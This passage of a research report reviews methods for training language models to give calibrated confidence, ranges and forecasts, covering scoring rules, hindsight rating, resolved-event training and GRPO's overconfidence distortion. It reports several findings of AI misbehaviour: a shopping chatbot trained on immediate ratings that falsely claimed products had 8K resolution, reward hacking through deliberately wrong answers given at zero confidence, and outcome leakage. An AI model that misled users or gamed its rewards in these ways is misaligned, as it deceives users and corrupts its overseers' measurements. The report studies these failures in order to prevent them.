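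In November 2026, Ellinger and Groh trained models to choose how detailed to make a single answer. They asked four open models when and where famous people were born and died, and sampled 20 answers to each question. The training target was the most specific value that at least 16 of the 20 answers supported. Gemma 4 31B's answers disagreed on the day the film director David Lean died, but all 20 put his death in April 1991, so the target was "April 1991". If no value had enough support, the target was "I don't know".

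The true dates were not used to choose these targets. All 20 of Gemma's answers gave 1898 as the birth year of the chemist Harold Urey, who was born in 1893, and the trained model gave the same wrong year. Agreement between answers shows what a model consistently believes, even if that belief is wrong.

The researchers used the true dates to score the trained models. A wrong answer scores −1 at any level of detail, and no answer scores 0. A right answer scores

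G = ln(1,000 / w) / ln(365,000)

where w is the width in years of the period named. Naming the right day scores 1, the right month 0.73, the right year 0.54, the right decade 0.36 and the right century 0.18. As in Yaniv and Foster's formula, informativeness depends on the logarithm of the width.

Suppose a model is certain of the year and thinks a particular day has probability p. Naming the year earns 0.54, while naming the day earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. The day is the better answer only if p is above about 77%. If the model is also certain of the month, p must be above 87%.

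These thresholds depend on the penalty for errors, which the researchers chose. With no penalty, naming the day would earn more on average than naming a year known with certainty whenever the day had more than a 54% chance of being right. Raising that threshold to 90% would require a penalty of about 3.6 points per wrong answer.

The table shows the results for dates. The shares of right answers exclude questions the model declined, and are calculated from the reported accuracy and the scores with and without the error penalty. The last column shows the untrained model's score if all dates more detailed than a certain level, such as the year, are cut to that level. The level was chosen afterward to give the best result.

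| Model | Right when it answered, before | After | Average score, before | After | Best fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 14% | 79% | −0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38% | 87% | −0.24 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% | 78% | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 51% | 64% | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

If we treat each date as a range, coverage is the share of answers that are right. Training brought coverage close to or above the 80% agreement threshold for the three smaller models, but not for Gemma, which would have scored better by always giving just the year. Gemma's sampled answers agreed so often that only 105 of its 4,339 targets for dates and places were "I don't know". After training, it declined only about 2% of the date questions.

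Results for places were also mixed. The three smaller models' scores rose, while Gemma's fell from 0.19 to 0.17. Ministral improved from −0.12 to 0.05, mainly by answering fewer questions. Its errors fell from 56% of questions to 6%, but it gave no answer to about 62%.

Some of this behavior carried over to new topics, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married. All four models became more accurate, and all four gave less detailed answers more often on questions where they had been less confident before training. But Gemma also guessed more. In one comparison, its untrained version gave the better answer to 1,103 questions. On 916 of these, the untrained version said it didn't know, while the trained version gave a wrong answer.

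### Toward rewards for ranges

If RLCR were applied directly to ranges, it would favor uselessly wide ones, so a reward for ranges must also penalize width, as the interval score does.

Other methods train a model to describe a whole distribution, from which a developer could calculate a range. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR to several answers at once. In one example, a model gives tuberculosis a probability of 40% and pneumonia and bronchitis 30% each. On a set of medical cases, the trained model's three suggestions included 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three samples from an ordinary RLCR model. But its first suggestion was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary model.

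For numbers, Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, used the spread of repeated estimates as the measure of uncertainty. Their reward is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper scoring rule for whole distributions, with its sign reversed so that higher is better. For K estimates p₁, …, p_K and a true value y, it is

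−(average distance of the estimates from y) + ½ × (average distance between estimates)

where the second average covers all K² ordered pairs, including each estimate paired with itself. The first part rewards accuracy, and the second stops the estimates from collapsing onto one number. Each estimate earns the difference between the reward for the full set and the reward without it.

Suppose a renovation took 15 weeks and the model's estimates were 13, 14 and 18. A reward based on squared error would rank 18 last because it is furthest from 15. Park and colleagues' reward gives 14 and 18 about 0.36 each and 13 only 0.11, because 18 is the only estimate above the true value and 13 adds little once 14 is included.

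They trained Qwen3-4B this way to predict how much time or memory programs use and properties of molecules such as solubility. Averaged over five datasets, the coverage of its 90% intervals was off by 3 percentage points, compared with 15 points after ordinary fine-tuning on the right numbers and 42 points with a squared-error reward. They applied the same statistical correction to the spread in all three cases, so the 3-point error is not the result of training alone. Training also made the estimates themselves more accurate.

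This is the closest evidence that a reward based on true values can produce honest ranges. However, the model outputs only single numbers, so someone has to sample it many times to calculate a range. A user who asks once would see "14 weeks" and no sign of the spread.

*GPU Forecasters* (2026) describes a reward for a model's stated uncertainty. The model assigns a probability to each of several bins of possible speedup for a piece of GPU code. The reward combines a point for picking the right bin with a CRPS term, which penalizes probability placed one bin from the truth less than probability placed far away.

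The interval score appears in the reward described in *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026), but the model in that paper works on tables of data and doesn't chat with users. The reward has six parts, including separate terms for coverage and excess width. No known study has used the interval score to train a chat model to state ranges, although one may exist.

Such a study would have to deal with differences in scale, because a miss of 10,000 votes would far outweigh a miss of three weeks if the reward used raw numbers. Qin and Andriushchenko solved this problem for measurement by applying the interval score to logarithms, which keeps it proper. Lower scores are better. If the renovation takes 15 weeks, a 90% range of 11 to 12 weeks scores about 4.6, and one of 8 to 20 weeks scores about 0.9. Ranges of 11 to 12 million and 8 to 20 million would get the same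 two scores if the answer were 15 million.

The interval score would also avoid the kind of hacking that Tan and colleagues found. An RLCR model can give an answer that is sure to be wrong and report zero confidence in it, but under the interval score, a range that is sure to miss only increases the penalty. Refusing to answer could still be a loophole, because every range has a positive penalty and a model would learn to give none if refusals had no penalty.

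### After training ends

Calibration learned on known answers carries over only partly to other subjects. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 3 points there and 21 on other question sets, still much better than the untrained model's 40. The model also remained overconfident after RLCR when it gave different answers to the same question on repeated attempts. Its confidence in these contradictory answers often added up to more than 100%.

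Preference training could undo some of the improvement. Damani and colleagues started from a base model and measured calibration right after RLCR, so their results don't show what happens if the model is later trained on raters' choices. Suppose a calibrated model states an honest 60% nine times as often as an inflated 95%, and 60 of 100 raters prefer the inflated version. With τ at 0.1, the model that maximizes the preference training objective would state 95% about six times as often as 60%.

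A developer could avoid this by training calibration last. ReDoubt, one of the methods Wang and colleagues tested, adjusts only the confidence of a model that has already finished training on right-or-wrong rewards. It reduced calibration error from 31.5 to 16.9 points on math and from 51.5 to 24.0 on general questions, with almost no change in accuracy. The experiments did not test whether it would work as well after preference training.

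Questions about the future are a harder test of calibration than questions on new subjects. When the answer is already known, a model can learn to recognize whether it remembers a fact or has made a reasoning mistake. Neither skill helps much in judging whether a delivery of tiles will be late. Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs are closer to forecasting, because the model had to notice that it lacked information. But the missing facts still existed, and all the test questions had known answers.

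## Rewards that wait for the outcome

To train a model's judgment of future events, a developer has to make the reward depend on real or simulated outcomes. The developer can either show raters a consequence of the answer before they rate it, or replace the raters with a score computed from events that have already ended.

### Rating an answer in hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) still uses a rater and distinguishes two ways of valuing advice. The foresight value is the benefit a user expects after reading the advice. The hindsight value is the benefit expected from outcomes that a separate "world model" predicts without seeing the conversation. Both use the same preferences, but only the foresight value depends on what the advice has led the user to believe.

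Suppose a television has a 10% chance of meeting a customer's needs. If a suitable purchase is worth 1 point and an unsuitable one −1, the true expected value of buying it is −0.8. A chatbot that falsely praises the television might convince the customer that the chance is 90%, which raises the foresight value to 0.8. The hindsight value stays at −0.8 because the praise doesn't affect the world model. Even an inaccurate world model removes the incentive to mislead, since the chatbot can't influence the model's errors.

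In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the rater judges the conversation only after the user has acted on the advice and the world model has simulated what happens next. Liang and colleagues tested this mainly in a simulated shop. The chatbot could see three products, each with a price and eight features, while the customer had to ask about them. A customer who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature got −1. For a suitable purchase, utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

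A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, simulated the customers and raters and also served as the world model. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training method | When raters judged | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
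| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell. A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable, yet nearly all of them gave top ratings. In one example, none of the televisions had 8K resolution, but the chatbot said that two did. The chatbot trained with hindsight feedback correctly said that none did.

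Simulations from a weaker model also helped. When the chatbot's own model replaced the 70B model as the world model in PPO training, utility was 0.12 instead of 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with versions of Llama 3 8B trained with DPO. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers next learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone rated the service again.

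| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots, so their ratings did not reveal that one was misleading customers. This is good evidence that the timing of ratings affects what a model learns, although the ratings used in training came from a language model, not people.

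### What hindsight would do for ranges

The shopping experiments tested false claims about products. A range of 11 to 12 weeks is different because it can be an honest estimate and still turn out wrong. To apply RLHS to renovations, one could simulate a duration, say 15 weeks, and show it to the rater along with both answers. The rater would then see that the actual duration fell outside the 11-to-12-week range but within the 8-to-20-week range.

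One simulated outcome gives as little evidence about coverage as one real outcome. Thousands of comparisons would give more, but raters who pick the narrower interval when both contain the outcome could still push coverage well below 90%.

The simulated durations would also have to be realistic. Whether a television has 8K resolution can be checked against a product list, but a world model can only estimate how long a renovation will take, and language models tend to be overconfident in such estimates. Suppose real durations average 14 weeks with a standard deviation of 3.65, as in the earlier illustration, but simulated ones vary only half as much. A range of 11 to 17 weeks would then contain 90% of the simulated durations but only about 59% of the real ones. Keeping the world model separate from the answer prevents manipulation but doesn't correct a mistake that both models share.

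### Training on resolved events

Real outcomes avoid that problem. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The model read a question and some news headlines and stated a probability p that the event would happen. Its reward was

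R = −(p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This is the Brier score with its sign reversed. RLCR adds a similar penalty to a reward for correct answers, but here the probability is the whole answer, so the model can't gain by answering wrongly on purpose.

The researchers trained on 10,000 Polymarket questions and, in a second set of experiments, added 100,000 automatically generated ones. They tested the models on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 50% would give a score of 0.25. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points. ReMax and modified GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms. The ReMax result combines seven forecasts per question.

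| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 8.9 |
| Trained with ReMax | 0.190 | 6.2 |
| Trained with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 5.4 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 9.3 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 4.3 |

Training on outcomes made the model more accurate and better calibrated. It overtook o1, a much larger model that was among the best at the time, but remained well behind market prices.

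In *Future-as-Label* (January 2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues generated questions directly from news articles, which removed the need for a betting market. They trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions, this time with the logarithmic score as the reward. They tested it separately on 500 generated questions and on 293 that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting site.

| Model | Metaculus Brier score | Metaculus calibration error | Generated questions, Brier score | Generated questions, calibration error |
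|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 21.8 | 0.243 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 10.4 | 0.198 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 19.1 | 0.226 | 17.0 |

Calibration error fell by half on the Metaculus questions and by about two thirds on the generated ones. The trained model also beat an untrained model seven times its size. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained Qwen3-32B did not improve its calibration on either test, so averaging out random variation can't explain the gain.

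### Avoiding the wait without leaking the answer

These studies avoided a months-long wait for rewards by using events that had already happened. A developer picks a past date, collects only what had been published by then, and has the model use that information to forecast something that happened later. A program can score the forecast immediately.

The outcome can leak to the model before it makes its forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. The information supplied with the question may include something from after the forecast date, or the model may have seen the outcome in its original training data. Either leak makes the model's test results look better than they should. In training, a leak could also encourage overconfidence, because a model that can see the answer gets the highest reward by stating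 0% or 100%.

In the Polymarket study, every forecast date in the test set came after the last training question had resolved. The researchers also used a language model to exclude test questions whose news stories revealed information from after the forecast date. The forecasting model trained on each question only once, in chronological order, because repeated passes led it to memorize outcomes.

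Even choosing which questions to include can reveal the answer. A question such as "Will X happen before Y?" may resolve early if X happens but stay open for years if it doesn't. A set containing only resolved questions would have too many "yes" answers. The researchers therefore tested only on questions whose original closing dates had passed when they built the dataset.

Renovation records would have the same problem. Among jobs that started 15 weeks ago, only the quick ones have finished. A developer who trained on every finished job would include too many short ones and teach the model to underestimate. The developer could reduce this bias by using only jobs that started so long ago that nearly all of them have finished.

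In *Future-as-Label*, another language model looked up the outcomes without seeing the forecasts. Its mistakes add noise to the rewards, but the forecasting model can't influence those mistakes. To keep outcomes out of the forecasting model's original training data, Turtel and colleagues used only events that resolved after its knowledge cutoff, the date when that data ends.

### Several forecasts from one outcome

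In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to look for its own evidence. Their system, published in October, searches a dated collection of news articles, reads some of them and gives a probability for each possible outcome. It forecasts the same event on several dates, with access to more articles each time. All of these forecasts are scored against the eventual outcome.

The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air on 3,965 forecasting tasks drawn from 1,028 events. All of the events happened after the model's public release, a date that outsiders can check more easily than its knowledge cutoff. Forecasting the same event from several dates doesn't create new outcomes, so if an unlikely event happened, it distorts the rewards for every date.

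The Brier scores below add the squared errors for all possible outcomes of an event, so they are higher than those for yes-or-no questions. Forecast-Dojo and FutureX are sets of forecasting questions, here covering March to May 2026.

| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
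| Trained on several dates per event | 0.626 | 0.528 |

On Forecast-Dojo, training on several dates helped early forecasts most. It lowered the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before an event resolved and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

Better forecasts could come from finding better articles or from drawing better conclusions. When Ye and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 lower. When they kept the forecaster the same and changed only which model chose the articles, the trained model's selection lowered the score by 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities. An assistant needs the same skill to choose the width of a range.

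### How a proper score can train overconfidence

A proper score gives a model the highest average reward when it reports the probability it believes, but the training algorithm can change that reward before the model learns from it. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this problem in GRPO. The algorithm samples a group of answers to the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. It then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive values more probable and answers with negative values less probable.

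Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards keeps updates similar in size across questions. But those rewards may be close together if an event happens and far apart if it doesn't, so the division can magnify updates more in one case than in the other.

Bereket and Leskovec illustrate this with an event that has a 70% chance of happening. Suppose the model forecasts 60%, 70% and 80% once each, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The last two columns average over both outcomes, weighted by their true probabilities. The forecast with the highest value gains the most from training.

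| Forecast | Reward if the event happens | Reward if it doesn't | Average push without dividing | Average push after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.005 | −0.53 |
| 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | 0.017 | 0.08 |
| 80% | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.012 | 0.45 |

Training would favor the honest 70%, but dividing by the standard deviation makes it strongly favor 80%. If the event happens, the three rewards have a standard deviation of only 0.12, so dividing magnifies their differences about 8.5 times. If it doesn't happen, the standard deviation is 0.28 and the differences grow only 3.5 times, so the overconfident forecast's gain grows more than its loss.

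Ye and colleagues derived a formula for the forecast that training favors when groups are large. For two possible outcomes, it is approximately

(p/σ₁) / [p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀]

where p is the true probability, σ₁ is the standard deviation of the rewards if the event happens, and σ₀ is the standard deviation if it doesn't. With the numbers in the example, the favored forecast is about 85%.

The target then moves as the model follows it. When forecasts cluster around one value, the target odds are roughly the true odds multiplied by the model's current odds. If the true probability is 70% and the model's forecasts are near 70%, the target odds are 7:3 times 7:3, or about 84%. Once the model reaches 84%, the target becomes 93%. Forecasts keep drifting toward 100% for any event more likely than not, and toward 0% for any event less likely than not.

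Bereket and Leskovec observed this effect when they simulated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each category with its own chance of a "yes". A model trained with GRPO learned to forecast 99% for every category above 50% and 1% for every category below, with a calibration error of 23.9 percentage points. Leaving out the division cut the error to 0.2 points.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of real gene experiments. Calibration error was 29.2 points with the division and 3.6 without it. When they counted any forecast above 50% as a "yes", accuracy was nearly the same, at 67% and 68%, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the problem.

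Forecasting studies on real events found the same pattern. In the Polymarket study, standard GRPO led the model to put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% for a version without the division. However, some of the modified version's answers mixed English with Chinese or turned into gibberish. Turtel and colleagues made this less common by adding penalties for such text.

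In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the division worsened forecasts with either the Brier score or the logarithmic score as the reward. It mostly harmed calibration, and the model still picked the right outcome about as often as before. They also showed that with more than two possible outcomes, the distortion can make forecasts too cautious or shift probability between outcomes, although their own models became overconfident.

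### The same distortion applied to ranges

The division would cause problems for the interval score too. Suppose the ranges in a group are stated at 90% confidence, share a midpoint, differ slightly in width, and either all contain the truth or all miss it. If they contain it, each extra week of width loses 1 point. If they miss, an extra week still loses that point, but it also moves the nearer bound half a week closer to the truth, which recovers 10 points for a net gain of 9. Widening therefore improves the expected score until the chance of a miss falls to 10%, which matches the stated confidence.

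Dividing by the standard deviation makes the 1-point loss and the 9-point gain equal in size. Widening a range then helps only until the chance of a miss falls to 50%. Ranges labeled 80%, 90% or 99% would all end up containing the truth half the time, because the stated confidence affects the score only through the size of the penalty.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows a related effect for a reward whose scale indicates how reliable a model's answers must be. If a group contains only two different rewards in fixed proportions, dividing by their standard deviation removes the information about that reliability target. No known study has tested for this effect with ranges, but a developer who uses the interval score with GRPO should leave out the division.

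### Choosing between proper scores

Even without the division, different proper scores can produce different forecasters. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B on the same 7,076 questions and changed only the reward score. All five scores make the true probability the best forecast. The table shows results on 965 other questions.

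| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 4.3 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 5.7 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 5.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 4.5 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 9.5 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 11.0 |

The scores differ in where they penalize errors most. If an event happens, lowering the forecast from 10% to 1% raises the Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the logarithmic penalty from 2.3 to 4.6. The Beta(8,8) score is most sensitive near 50% and rewards a model little for distinguishing 5% from 10%. That may explain its poor calibration here, since only 28.5% of the test events happened.

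Models with similar Brier scores also made different kinds of errors. The researchers estimated how much of each model's improvement came from less bias, more use of relevant information, and less random variation between forecasts. The model trained on the Brier score gained most from information, while the one trained on the logarithmic score had the least random variation. Low variation would matter more to a user who asks once than to a company that averages many forecasts.

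Most of these comparisons use only one training run per score. Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier and logarithmic runs with three random seeds and found that small differences in overall performance depended on the seed, but the two scores still led to different kinds of errors. Training on outcomes mattered more than the choice of score, since every trained model beat the untrained one on both measures.

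### Late outcomes and lucky guesses

Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* that outcomes have drawbacks as rewards because they arrive late, are very noisy and can reward lucky guesses. They checked 150 attempts by AI agents to forecast 30 Polymarket questions and found that attempts with errors in the research or reasoning predicted the right outcome about as often as those without.

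Their alternative, published in November, is a rubric that a language model judge can apply before the event resolves. Without access to the outcome, the judge scores how well the agent searched, weighed evidence, reasoned, chose its probabilities and kept track of earlier findings. Each of these five areas has three criteria, scored from 0 to 2, and the reward is the average, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Serious faults, such as inventing a fact, bring a reward of −1.

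The researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B this way. They also gave it a tool for summarizing its findings and clearing the rest from its working text, and trained it on examples of how to use the tool. The table shows Brier scores on 126 Polymarket questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.221 |
| With the summary tool | 0.193 |
| After training on examples | 0.162 |
| After rubric training with PPO | 0.147 |
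| Market prices | 0.134 |

Rubric training therefore accounts for only 0.015 of the 0.074 total improvement on this test. It helped more on ForecastBench, another set of forecasting questions, where it lowered the score from 0.192 to 0.151. Without the summary tool and the examples, rubric training with PPO made the Polymarket forecasts worse than the original model's.

The trained model made 26 forecasts with more than 90% confidence, and all of them were right. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a forecaster with a 95% chance of being right each time would get all 26 right about a quarter of the time.

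The ablations compare tools and training stages but not rubric rewards with outcome rewards, so they don't show which rewards work better. The complaint about delay also applies less to training on past events. A proper score rewards lucky guesses on individual questions but corrects for them over many. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 99% scores 0.09 Brier points better than an honest 70% when the event happens and 0.49 worse when it doesn't, so on average it scores 0.08 worse.

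A rubric also brings back the timing problem. Its judge, like a human rater, scores an answer before the outcome is known and may mistake a plausible justification for a sound one. Chai and colleagues prove that rubric rewards can reduce noise without changing what a model learns on average, but the proof assumes that the rubric's scores match the expected rewards from outcomes. Checking that assumption requires outcomes. For ranges, a judge could check whether an assistant had looked up similar renovations, but could not count how many of its ranges contained the true value until the outcomes were known.

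### Outcome rewards for numeric ranges

All the forecasting models in these training studies gave probabilities for events, not ranges for quantities. It seems that no one has yet trained a chat model on the coverage and width of its ranges, though some studies have come close.

*Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) asks forecasting systems for seven quantiles of an unknown number, which together give a median and ranges at 50%, 80% and 90% confidence. It combines the interval scores of the three ranges with the error of the median:

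[½ × |y − median| + 0.25 × S₅₀ + 0.10 × S₈₀ + 0.05 × S₉₀] / 3.5

Here y is the true value and S is the interval score at each confidence level. Lower scores are better. If a renovation takes 15 weeks, the honest assistant from the illustration, with a median of 14 weeks and a 90% range of 8 to 20, scores about 0.9. An assistant with a median of 11.5 weeks and ranges that all lie within 11 to 12 weeks scores about 3.3. The paper describes the score as a way to evaluate forecasts, but a developer could reverse its sign and use it as a reward.

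*From Critic to Confidence* (2026) uses numeric outcomes in training. Its reward falls as the model's estimate gets further from the true number. PPO already trains a second component, the critic, to predict the reward, so the critic's prediction can measure confidence in the estimate. The model still outputs a single number, as in Park and colleagues' experiments with repeated estimates.

Park and colleagues show why a squared-error reward for single estimates removes useful variation. If the true duration is equally likely to be 10 or 18 weeks, an estimate of 14 has an expected squared error of 16. A model that answers 10 half the time and 18 half the time has an expected squared error of 32, even though its answers match the possible durations exactly. The reward pushes every estimate toward 14, which removes the spread that a developer could have used to calculate an honest range.

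Most of what a developer would need to train a model on ranges already exists. Qin and Andriushchenko's method turns news articles into numeric questions, and could use older articles for training and newer ones for testing. The model would give a 90% range using only information available on the forecast date, and a program would compute the interval score from the published figure. But news reports would mostly provide questions about prices, votes and casualties. A model for household renovations would need builders' records of when each job started and finished and what the builder knew beforehand.

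Training on past events also leaves out the effect a forecast can have on its own outcome, a problem that Xu and colleagues identify for future research. A builder who learns that the client expects to move back in after 12 weeks may hire more workers or cut corners to finish on time. If a developer rewarded an assistant based on outcomes that its estimates had influenced, a range could score well because people had worked to meet it.
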